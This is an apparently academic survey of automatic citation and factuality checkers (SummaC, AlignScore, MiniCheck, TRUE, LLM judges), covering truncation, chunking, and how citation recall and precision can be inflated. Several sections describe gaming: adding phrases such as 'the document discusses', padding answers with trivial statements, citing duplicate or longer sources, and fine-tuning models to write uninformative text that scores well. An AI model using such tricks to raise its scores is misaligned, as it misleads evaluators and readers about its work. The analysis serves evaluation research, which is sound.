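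BERT initially learned to recognise paraphrases from question pairs on Quora, a question-and-answer site. It scored 90.5% on Quora's own test but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. After about 12,000 PAWS pairs joined its training data, it scored 85.0% on them, with no loss on the original test. Transfer between domains was weaker. On PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, the DIIN model scored 46.0 without any PAWS training, 70.5 after training on Quora pairs, and 92.9 after training on Wikipedia pairs. (These scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 100.)

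Training on PAWS therefore prepares a model well for the swapped-roles error. It helps less with a lost condition or attribution, because PAWS pairs rarely separate a clause from the "if" or "said that" before it. PAWS labels also mark paraphrase rather than entailment, and a sentence can follow from another without being a paraphrase of it.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset of over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and some synthetic edits. The evidence before and after an edit is nearly identical, so word overlap barely distinguishes the two versions, and a model that ignores the evidence can't distinguish them at all. Training on VitaminC raised accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact verification and by 6% on adversarial NLI.

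Together, the two datasets give good reason to expect TRUE to do better than BERT on swapped roles, dates and numbers, but neither includes many examples of dropped conditions. VitaminC's gains were also modest, and TRUE's training data still included SNLI and MNLI, with their artefacts.

TRUE's size may help as well. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) compared training sets for T5, the family of language models to which TRUE belongs, on the eleven collections in the TRUE benchmark. Its synthetic dataset beat MNLI by 8.58% on average with the smallest T5 model, but by only 2.96% with the 11-billion-parameter version. Larger models' performance depended less on the choice of training data, so BERT's failure rates on HANS probably overstate how often a checker of TRUE's size would fail. An average over eleven collections could still hide a serious weakness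 on one kind of sentence.

### Surface features in factuality metrics

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tests six metrics that score a summary or claim against its source. QuestEval generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv uses an NLI model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of evaluation. The sixth is a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the test data consists of summaries, but it also includes claims from the 2023 audit of search engines by Liu and colleagues.

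To test how well surface features predict human factuality labels, the researchers trained a small neural network on measures such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words, and the length of the source relative to the summary. They called an example easy when the network was right and confident, and hard when it was wrong and not unusually uncertain. All six metrics did best on the easy examples and worse on the hard ones, with especially sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv.

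These results are consistent with the metrics relying on surface features, but they don't prove it. The network predicted human judgements rather than the metrics' scores. The examples it got wrong may also be harder for any reader, and some may be mislabelled. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, Ramprasad and Wallace had no human scores on the hard examples for comparison.

The next experiment is more direct because it changes the text. It used summaries whose errors people had corrected with as few edits as possible, and summaries that a GPT-4 model had rewritten without changing the meaning. A good metric should score the corrected versions higher and the harmless rewrites about the same. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections. Four metrics' scores rose sharply when a rewrite left the error in place and only added an irrelevant sentence from the source, often by as much as when the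 error was fixed. Only the GPT-4o-mini prompt's scores consistently rose after corrections and stayed about the same after most harmless edits.

MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negation to express the same meaning, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed". The pattern resembles the negation cue in SNLI, but Ramprasad and Wallace did not trace its cause.

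The researchers then tried to raise the scores with text that has no factual content. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries they replaced. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting an error did. Scores from the GPT-4o-mini prompt hardly changed.

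Some individual changes were much larger, though the researchers chose these examples for effect. AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cut-off of 0.5. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below that cut-off. ALCE checks sentences one at a time, so a separate filler sentence could not raise the score of the sentence next to it. The filler sentence could still pass the check itself, as MiniCheck's score of 0.98 for the bare fragment "The document discusses" suggests.

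Ramprasad and Wallace argue that the metrics should handle summaries like this, even if nobody writes them, because developers present the metrics as suitable for any pair of source and summary. The case for this is stronger with gaming, because a system optimised to raise a score may well produce sentences that the checker's developers never expected.

The GPT-4o-mini prompt had a different weakness, in that it sometimes favoured a true claim over the one the document supported. When the researchers gave it Wikipedia-style documents altered to support a false claim, it scored the unsupported true claim higher in about 3% of cases, whereas with accurate documents it scored the unsupported false claim higher in 0.2%. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed with the altered documents. The effect is small, but it is another way of judging a statement without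 the source, and a citation checker that did this would accept a true statement attached to the wrong page.

### Which shortcuts persist in newer checkers

Swapped roles seem to be much less of a problem for recent checkers than they were for BERT. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of assistants that answer questions about meetings, had GPT-5.2 plant one error in each of 239 correct answers. MARC, the study's automatic evaluator, caught 93 of the 95 errors that credited a remark to the wrong speaker, 55 of the 58 that reversed a claim, and all 12 that changed the timing of events. It caught only 44 of the 56 changed numbers, and those 12 misses account for most of the 20 overall (the paper's text puts the number at 14, which does not match its own counts). A wrong digit is hard to catch for any checker that responds to general similarity, because the rest of the answer still matches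 the transcript. These figures are detection rates on planted errors, which a checker can raise by flagging too much.

*NumPert* (2025) tests numbers more specifically. It alters the figures in true claims to make them false, then compares a model's accuracy before and after. It also tries a prompt that warns the model about such changes, which could show whether the model can't detect them or detects them only when warned.

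Lost hedges and attributions are harder still to detect. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. Its detector found changes in negation with an F1 of 0.91 on kinds of text it wasn't tuned for, but it found only about half of the lost hedges and attributions. Negation relies on a small, fixed set of words, whereas writers can hedge or attribute a claim in many ways. In one example, one of the paper's checks missed a change from "1.2 million dollars" to "1.2 million euros", but a separate check caught it.

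Training a checker on specific kinds of error can greatly improve its detection of hallucinations. In *InFi-Check* (2026), the best general model given one example in its prompt detected 60.2% of the texts with hallucinations, while the paper's two trained checkers detected 91.4% and 92.8%. The trained checkers were slightly worse than some of the prompted models at recognising texts without errors, and in a few cases they flagged acceptable condensing, such as using one exhibit to stand for a museum's whole list. Using them to score citations would reduce false acceptances but would sometimes penalise a fair summary.

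Prompted language models also react to surface features when judging answers in general. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini were no less biased than open ones, and less likely to mention the cues that influenced them. A checker's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that it used the source. Both papers study overall judgments of answers, which leave more room for bias than the narrow question of whether a source supports a sentence. Several of the models tested are also well behind current ones.

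*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) is closer to the task, since it compares eight language models on whether a cited page supports a claim. In its worked example, a textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum and the claim calls it a finite sum, so a single word makes the claim false. Six language models produced the reference labels, and they disagreed on 115 decisions about factual support. Such disagreements help identify doubtful cases, but if all six models made the same mistake, the benchmark would count it as correct and penalize a judge that had read the source correctly.

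Even dedicated checkers can reject a statement just because its wording differs from the source. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used MiniCheck on AI-written summaries of résumés, then re-examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had given a support probability below 0.6. One of the researchers and two language models labelled the sentences, and most turned out to be paraphrases of the résumés. The paper therefore treats MiniCheck's count of flagged sentences as an upper limit on the unsupported content. In a citation metric, these false rejections would lower the score of a system that paraphrases its sources, but not of one that copies them.

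## Checking long cited documents: truncation, chunks and aggregation

NLI models are trained on short premises, often a single sentence, but answer engines and research agents cite whole web pages and reports. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested checkers on pages cited in Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines. Those pages average 1,841 words, while the statements citing them average 22. An evaluator has to fit such a page into a checker built for a paragraph, and how they do this can change the verdict on the same statement and page.

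### Truncation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many checkers accept only about 512 of them. When the input is longer, software often keeps only the beginning. It may do this without warning, and the checker still returns a 1 or a 0. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, ran into this limit with the same audit's pages and warned that truncation could make the metrics unreliable.

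If a checker keeps only the first 512 words of a 1,841-word page, it receives 28% of the text. If the evidence were equally likely to be anywhere on the page, truncation would remove it for roughly 72% of supported statements, and the checker should reject them. Web pages often put their main facts first, so the real loss is probably smaller. Statements about details and exceptions would lose their evidence most often.

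Truncation can also cause false acceptances. If a news page opens with a death toll of 40 and ends with a correction that lowers it to 14, a checker that receives only the opening will accept the statement that 40 people died. False acceptances offset false rejections in the average score, so it may look reasonable even when many of the verdicts are wrong.

Truncation can do more damage when the statement comes after the source, as it does in TRUE's input format. Software that shortens the input from the end then removes the statement first and leaves the model with nothing to check.

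Truncation can also mislabel training data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, retrained a checker using only sources of fewer than 512 tokens, because truncating longer ones could remove the sentence that supports the claim. An example that loses its evidence this way keeps its "supported" label, so it teaches the checker to accept claims without evidence.

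### SummaC's sentence pairs

A checker can fail even when the whole document fits in its input. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, studied how to check summaries of news articles. In their opening example, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's third sentence. In their pilot experiments, NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

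Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and run the model on every pair. For the same example, this gives a matrix of entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
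| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the maximum of each column and averages the three results, which gives 0.67. The third column now exposes the unsupported sentence. Deleting that sentence would raise the score to 0.985. Adding a sentence copied from the document, with a probability of 1, would instead raise the score from 0.67 to 0.75 without fixing the error. This averaging helps explain why Ramprasad and Wallace could raise some metrics' scores by adding an irrelevant source sentence to a faulty summary.

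Laban and colleagues compared ways of combining scores for pairs of document and summary sentences, using six collections of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent summaries that a method identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Taking the maximum over document sentences and then the mean over summary sentences scored 72.1%. Replacing the maximum with a mean lowered this to 62.8%, and using a minimum lowered it to 55.7%. The maximum does better because most of an article is irrelevant to any one summary sentence, so a mean dilutes the high score from the one sentence that supports it.

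A maximum also depends on one number, which may be an error. SummaC-Conv, the second version, uses the whole column instead. It sorts the column's probabilities into 50 equal bands, counts the probabilities in each, and turns the counts into a score with weights learned from 10,000 synthetic examples. With five bands instead of 50, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. This version scored 74.4%. The counts don't record which document sentence produced which probability, so its score cannot reflect whether a later sentence withdraws an earlier one.

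The learned weights did not transfer well to newer data. Tang and colleagues tested both versions on ten collections, mostly of text written by language models. They split the documents into paragraphs because most examples require reasoning across sentences. With a fixed cut-off between "supported" and "not supported", SummaC-Conv scored 62.1% and SummaC-ZS 67.9%. Choosing a separate cut-off for each collection raised SummaC-Conv to 71.3%, but doing so requires human labels for every new kind of text.

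Splitting into sentences also matters less when the model is better trained. The next table shows SummaC-ZS's balanced accuracy in tests by Laban and colleagues, who checked each summary sentence separately.

| Document split into | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
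| Single sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Splitting greatly improved the poor score of the model trained only on MNLI, but slightly lowered the score of the model also trained on VitaminC, the collection built from Wikipedia edits. These tests used news articles, which averaged 33 sentences in one of the six collections, so they are weak evidence about reports many times that length. Still, they show that better training can provide some of the benefit of splitting.

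### Larger chunks in AlignScore and MiniCheck

A single sentence is often too small a premise, because its pronouns refer to earlier sentences and a claim may combine several facts. Later checkers therefore use chunks of a few hundred words. AlignScore, from 2023, splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text being checked into sentences. It compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages those scores. A citation check usually concerns one statement, so there is nothing to average and the score is that of the highest-scoring chunk.

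AlignScore's underlying model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. Wang and colleagues tested AlignScore on two sets of claims about research papers, with the papers capped at 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. They measured how often a checker ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so guessing scores 50. With the longer versions, AlignScore's score fell from 62.4 to 59.4 on the first set but rose from 71.8 to 75.2 on the second. Their retrained version scored higher on all four tests, but its score fell with the longer versions on both sets, from 71.4 to 60.7 and from 82.5 to 79.6. Chunking lets a checker process a paper of any length, but neither model did much better than guessing with the longer versions on the first set.

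Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck to combine facts within a chunk. To make training data, they had GPT-3.5 break a claim into separate facts and GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all these sentences and another version missing one of them. In one example, a document supports a stadium capacity of 3,000 only if it says both that the stadium once held 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity. A second method removes sentences from real news articles. Without the data from these two methods, the best MiniCheck model's average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

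The documents in this training data average fewer than 200 words, so the model learned to combine facts within a short text. MiniCheck also splits longer sources into chunks, which are about 500 words in the best model. A statement with several documents counts as supported if any one of them supports it. In the invented example about George Harrison, the correct statement that he was 25 would fail under this rule, because his birth date is in passage A and his album's release date is in passage B. ALCE instead joins the cited passages and checks them together. Tang and colleagues mention that an evaluator could join the documents for MiniCheck, but found this unnecessary on their data.

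The next table gives balanced accuracy on five of their ten collections. ClaimVerify comes from the 2023 audit, and WiCE pairs Wikipedia claims with the web pages they cite.

| Collection | Average source length in words | TRUE | AlignScore | MiniCheck, best model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT | 100 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| REVEAL | 103 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| LFQA | 380 | 61.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
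| WiCE | 1,683 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,841 | 59.5 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |

TRUE nearly matches GPT-4 on REVEAL's short passages but does little better than guessing on the long pages of WiCE and ClaimVerify. Length can't fully explain the gap, because TRUE also does poorly on LFQA, where the sources are much shorter, and the collections differ in their claims and labelling rules. Still, TRUE is the checker ALCE uses, and it may not work as well on web pages as on ALCE's own passages.

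Tang and colleagues used 350-token chunks with TRUE because that size suited the two graphics processors they had. Chunk size affects the score as well as the speed. A page of 1,841 words makes about 4 chunks of 500 words, 6 of 350, or 13 of 150, and each extra chunk gives the checker another chance to accept the statement.

### Retrieving the evidence before checking it

The evaluator can also rank the page's sentences or chunks by how closely they match the statement, then join the best few into one premise for the checker. This can bring together facts from distant parts of the page, and it produces one verdict instead of one per chunk.

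The metric that best judges support may not be the best at finding evidence. Zhang and colleagues split the audit's pages into chunks of at most 150 words and used passages marked by human annotators to label the chunks that contained evidence. They then compared seven metrics on two tasks. The first column below shows how well each metric separates full support from no support, where guessing scores 50. The second shows how high it ranks the first relevant chunk, where always ranking it first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5.

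| Metric | Method | Full support against none | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | Entailment | 92.65 | 0.846 |
| BERTScore | Similarity | 91.92 | 0.867 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 90.97 | 0.847 |
| BARTScore | Similarity | 87.65 | 0.881 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 85.32 | 0.776 |

Of the seven metrics, AutoAIS, which here uses the entailment model TRUE, was best at separating full support from none, but the similarity metrics BARTScore and BERTScore ranked chunks better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that entailment models are more easily misled by irrelevant text. A sensible design would therefore use a similarity metric to find the evidence and an entailment model to judge it, though the differences in ranking are small.

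TRUE scores 92.65 here and 59.5% on ClaimVerify, which uses statements and pages from the same audit. The two measures are not comparable, and this easier test leaves out partial support, which ClaimVerify counts as unsupported. But part of the gap may come from judging short, labelled chunks rather than searching a whole page for evidence.

Retrieval is also biased, because it favors text that resembles the statement, which is the text most likely to fool a checker that relies on word overlap. It may also miss a correction that shares few words with the statement it corrects. For example, "The agency withdrew this estimate in March" would rank low for a statement about reading progress, even if the estimate was about reading progress.

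### Checkers that read the whole page

Current general-purpose language models accept inputs far longer than most web pages, so an evaluator can give one the full text and ask for a single verdict. The model can then connect facts from different sections and take a late correction into account, though it may still overlook them. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had room for the whole page and beat every specialised checker on WiCE, but on ClaimVerify it scored 67.6%, well below the 77.4% of a MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters. Current models would probably do better than that January 2024 version of GPT-4, but the result is a reason to test a checker on long pages before relying on it.

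Smaller checkers remain in use because they cost less. Tang and colleagues estimated that checking their 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the best MiniCheck model. Prices have changed since, but training a model on a checker's verdicts still takes a very large number of checks. In their 2026 study of copying, Pham and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model as the training reward. It splits long passages into chunks at sentence boundaries and takes the highest chunk score, much as AlignScore did in 2023. For evaluation they added a larger prompted model, Gemma 4 31B, which reads the passages together. It agreed better with human labels, with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 against 0.75 for the MiniCheck model. That comparison used short retrieved passages, so it doesn't show how either model would handle a long report.

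### Why the maximum favours acceptance

Taking the maximum over chunks means that one "supported" verdict is enough to accept a statement, however many other chunks fail to support it. Suppose a statement has no support anywhere in the source, and the checker wrongly accepts it on any one chunk with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the probability that the checker accepts it on at least one of *n* chunks is

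1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and 20 chunks, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the checker would accept most unsupported statements that cite a 20-chunk report. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the error rate on each chunk would have to be about 0.26%.

The extra chunks also make supported statements more likely to be accepted. Suppose one chunk contains the evidence and the checker recognises it 80% of the time. When it misses the evidence, it may still accept the statement by mistake on another chunk, so the overall probability of acceptance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. The table applies both formulas to a system with 60% of its statements supported.

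| Chunks in the cited source | Unsupported statements accepted | Supported statements accepted | Expected citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 83% | 57% |
| 13 | 49% | 89% | 73% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 81% |

The same answers score 50% if each citation points to a single paragraph and 81% if it points to a long report. The second score is further from the true 60%, and the reader has more text to search.

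Real errors are not independent, so these figures show the high end of the effect. A checker that rejects a statement on one irrelevant chunk will probably reject it on the next, and errors tend to concentrate on particular statements, such as those that share a name and a number with many parts of the source. Suppose that for 10% of unsupported statements, the checker wrongly finds support in half of all chunks, and for the other 90% it never does. Its average error rate per chunk is 5%, but over 20 chunks it accepts only about 10% of unsupported statements. The true effect depends on how often a document repeats the words and subjects that mislead the checker, and a long report on one subject may repeat them often.

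Even without independence, adding a chunk can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, as long as the existing chunks stay the same. A rule that uses the maximum therefore never penalises a citation for including more text, even when the added text contradicts the statement.

### Evidence in two chunks, and later retractions

Chunking can cause a supported statement to be rejected when the evidence is split across chunks. In the stadium example, a long article might give the original capacity of 1,500 in its history section and, in a later section, mention the renovation that doubled it.

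| Premise | "The stadium holds 3,000 people" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk with the original capacity | 0 | No mention of the renovation |
| Chunk with the renovation | 0 | No original figure to double |
| Maximum of the two | 0 | False rejection |
| Both chunks joined | 1 | 2 × 1,500 = 3,000 |

Overlapping the chunks helps only if the two facts are close together. Larger chunks help more but bring back the problem of long premises. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their collections do not require a checker to combine widely separated evidence, so MiniCheck's good results on them don't show that it can.

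A retraction causes the opposite error. Suppose a report on a reading programme contains these two passages, several chunks apart:

- "Pupils in the programme gained four months of reading progress."
- "The agency withdrew the four-month estimate after finding that it had counted two schools twice."

An answer cites the report for the statement that pupils gained four months. The checker returns 1 for the chunk with the original sentence, which entails the statement, and 0 for the chunk with the retraction, which does not. The maximum is 1, so the statement passes, although a careful reader of the whole report would not affirm it. The same error occurs when a report sets out a critic's claims in one chunk and names the critic only in the next, because the first chunk on its own presents the claims as the report's findings.

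The checker could use contradictions as well as entailments, such as by rejecting a statement if any chunk contradicts it. Laban and colleagues gave SummaC-Conv both kinds of probability, and its accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point with any of three NLI models. They did not test how well this catches retractions. Tang and colleagues dropped the contradiction label because contradictions were rare in their data. Rejecting a statement over any contradiction would also create the many-chunks problem in reverse, since one false contradiction among 20 chunks would reject a well-supported statement.

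### What chunked scoring rewards

A system can raise its score under these rules by citing longer documents. If it cites a whole report instead of one section, the best-matching chunk is normally still there, and the other chunks give the statement more chances to be accepted. The reader then has to search the whole report to check the statement. ALCE prevents this by fixing its passages at 100 words, but live answer engines that cite web pages have no such limit. An engine that cites long reports may therefore outscore one that cites short articles, even if their statements are equally well supported.

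The rules also reward statements that stay close to a single source sentence, because these need only one chunk to support them. A statement that draws together several parts of a page may fail on every chunk. Pham and colleagues found that closer sentences were accepted more often even among those that did not count as copied. They took the non-vacuous sentences that two models had written themselves and sorted them by similarity to the nearest source sentence. The MiniCheck model used as the training reward accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the closest third.

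Part of that rise is legitimate, because sentences with more copied text really are more often supported. But a reader who asks an answer engine about a long report usually wants an answer that combines several parts of it, and a checker that takes the maximum score over chunks is most likely to reject sentences that combine parts.

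## How the recall and precision formulas can be satisfied cheaply

Even if a checker never made a mistake, a system could raise its citation scores without giving the reader better evidence. Recall and precision are averages, and the system influences which statements and citations go into them.

### Adding statements that are certain to pass

An answer with five statements, two of them supported, has a citation recall of 40%. If the system adds five trivial statements that its sources support, such as "The Northfield Bridge is a bridge", seven statements out of ten pass and recall rises to 70%. The three unsupported statements are still there, word for word. In general, if *k* of an answer's *n* statements are supported, adding *m* supported ones gives

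recall = (*k* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

The first filler sentence raises recall the most, from 40% to 50%. Reaching 90% would take 25 filler sentences, which any reader would notice, but one or two per answer could easily pass for ordinary wordiness.

ALCE's fluency and correctness scores catch answers that merely copy a passage, but they catch padding less well because a padded answer keeps all its original content. On ASQA, correctness counts the expected short answers that appear, and extra sentences can't remove any of them. Gao and colleagues cut each answer to its first 100 words before scoring fluency, so filler after that point has no effect on the fluency score. QAMPARI is better protected against padding because its correctness scores include the share of listed items that are right, which trivial items would lower.

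Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how padding affects a related score, factual precision. Programs like the popular FActScore split a text into short claims, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and report the share that are supported. Factual precision doesn't involve citations, but like citation recall it is an average over units that the writer chooses. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

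To see whether a model could learn this, the researchers wrote a few uninformative biographies and a few that repeated easy facts. They used these to generate training examples, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write in the same way when asked for an ordinary biography.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
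| Mistral, trained to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones while conveying almost nothing about the people. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must have learned a fact about a person before it can repeat it. That obstacle would matter less to a system that answers from retrieved sources, since they always supply a fact to repeat. Padding also raises scores little when they are already high. On medical questions, scored with a different metric called SAFE, Mistral's uninformative answers got 83.6% and its ordinary ones 83.4%.

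Padding can also hide errors. In another test, the researchers took the supported claims from clean biographies, made about half of them false, and appended filler sentences. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

CORE, their remedy, filters the claims before the program checks them. It picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another, so a repeated fact counts only once. The weight of a claim *c* is

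w(*c*) = the minimum, over all *h*, of −log P(*c* | *h*)

Each *h* is a statement that holds for almost any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists", and P is a model's estimate of the claim's probability given that statement. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 weighs 3.0. The filter drops claims that these statements already entail. Applying it to citation recall would remove the five trivial statements about the bridge and return the score to 40%.

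The filter lowers the scores of ordinary text too, from 83.4% to 71.3% on the medical questions, so scores with and without it aren't comparable. It also relies on entailment models of its own, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every kind of padding.

Repetition seems to matter much less in text that nobody has optimised for the score. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicates with CORE changed FActScore by at most two percent for all but one method of splitting the text. For that method, the score dropped by almost four percent. The method first rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own, which repeated the same background facts across sentences. A scorer that makes each statement self-contained may therefore create duplicates that were not in the original text.

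### Citing the same evidence several times

Citation precision can rise without any change to an answer's wording. Suppose an answer has one supported and one unsupported statement, each with one citation. Its precision and recall are both 50%. If the supported statement instead cites three copies of the same page, each copy supports it on its own, so all three citations count as precise. Precision rises to 3/4, or 75%, while recall stays at 50%.

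Without ALCE's limit of three citations per statement, ten copies would give a precision of 10/11, or 91%. Near-copies, such as the same agency report in several newspapers, would also work. Because ALCE gives every citation equal weight, a statement with three citations counts three times as much as a statement with one. A system can exploit this by adding more citations to the statements it is more confident about.

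*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset of about 7,000 Chinese summaries with human-annotated citations, calculates precision for each sentence, then averages over sentences. The answer above scores 50% under this rule, with or without the extra copies.

Their version of citation recall creates the opposite incentive. It is the number of supporting documents a sentence cites divided by the number of supporting documents retrieved, where support can be full or partial. (They report ALCE's kind of recall separately, as the AIS score.) Suppose three of five retrieved documents fully support a sentence and the other two are irrelevant. If the sentence cites one of the three, its precision is 100% and its recall is 33%, which gives an F1 of 50%. If it cites all five, its precision is 60% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 75%. Citing all five scores higher,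 although it sends the reader to two irrelevant documents.

### Leaving sentences out of the count

ALCE gives an uncited statement a recall of 0 but computes precision only over the citations present. If a system predicts that a statement will fail the recall check, it can therefore remove the citation without lowering recall. In the example with one supported and one unsupported statement, this raises precision from 50% to 100%.

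A recall score that covered only cited statements would be even easier to raise. The score for the answer with two supported statements out of five would rise from 40% to 100% if the system removed the citations from the other three. Those three statements would still be unsupported, and the reader would no longer have links to check.

However, giving every uncited sentence a zero is too strict. Deng and colleagues give the example of an uncited introductory sentence saying that a papaya may taste bitter for several reasons, followed by sentences that supply the reasons and the citations. Under their rule, a sentence is scored if it has a citation, or if the other cited sentences in the answer, taken together, do not entail it. The papaya sentence is not scored because the cited sentences entail it.

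The rule exempts a sentence from evaluation only if a *cited* sentence entails it, to close a loophole that Deng and colleagues identify. If uncited sentences also counted, a system could write "The bridge cost $900 million" and "The price of the bridge was $900 million", both without citations, and neither would be evaluated because each entails the other.

To test the rule, the researchers had their evaluator predict which documents each sentence in the human-written summaries should cite, and compared the predictions with the annotators' citations. Precision was 77.7% when every sentence counted, 81.7% under the rule, and 82.4% when the annotators' choices determined which sentences needed citations. The automatic rule therefore achieved most of the possible improvement.

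*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more lenient recall, which excludes an uncited statement from the calculation if the retrieved passages, taken together, do not entail it. This is meant to avoid penalizing common knowledge, such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly", and transitions that introduce the next part of an answer. But the retrieved passages don't entail an invented fact either, so the rule doesn't penalize an uncited one. The table compares how the four rules treat uncited sentences.

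| Uncited sentence | ALCE | Cited sentences only | Deng and colleagues, AIS score | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction that well-supported cited sentences entail | 0 | Left out | Left out | 0 |
| Common knowledge missing from the sources | 0 | Left out | 0 | Left out |
| New fact found in the sources | 0 | Left out | 0 | 0 |
| Invented fact | 0 | Left out | 0 | Left out |

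The lenient rule penalizes an invented fact less than a real one that the system didn't cite. No rule in the table separates common knowledge from invention. An entailment test alone can't either, because neither follows from the sources, so someone has to judge whether the sentence needs a citation.

In Qian and colleagues' tests, the lenient rule made only a modest difference. GPT-3.5's recall rose from 52.6% to 54.0% on ASQA, and from 74.2% to 78.3% on WebGLM-QA, another set of questions with long answers. But the models tested had not been trained to exploit the rule, so the results don't show how much it could inflate a score.

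### Good citations that count as irrelevant

ALCE penalizes partly supporting citations so heavily that a well-cited answer can lose most of its precision. In the earlier example about George Harrison, passage A gave his date of birth and passage B gave the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music". Suppose passage E, from another page, also gives his date of birth, and a statement that Harrison was born in February 1943 and released "Wonderwall Music" in November 1968 cites all three passages.

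None of the three passages, A, B and E, supports the whole statement alone. A counts as irrelevant because B and E together still support the statement without it, and E counts as irrelevant because A and B do too. Only B counts as precise, so the statement's precision is 1/3. If the system had cited three copies of one page containing both dates, precision would have been 100%.

When Gao and colleagues compared the metric with human judgments, annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" labels. The researchers attribute this to the checker's inability to recognise partial support, although ordinary checker errors may explain some of the disagreement.

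Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2023 audit of search engines by asking people to distinguish full, partial and no support. They counted a citation as precise if it fully supported the statement. They also counted one that partly supported it if the citations together gave full support and none did alone. All three Harrison citations pass this test, but a checker that returns only yes or no can't apply it.

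Qian and colleagues redefine precision in a way that needs only yes-or-no verdicts. A citation *c* is relevant to a statement *s* if either of these holds:

(a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 1

(b) There is a set *C*′ of the other citations for which φ(*C*′, *s*) = 0 and φ(*c* and *C*′ joined, *s*) = 1

To be relevant, a citation must support the statement on its own or complete a set that was insufficient without it. Passages A and E each complete the set containing only B, and B completes the set containing only A, so all three are now relevant. Passage C, which describes Beatles recording sessions, still fails because it doesn't complete any set.

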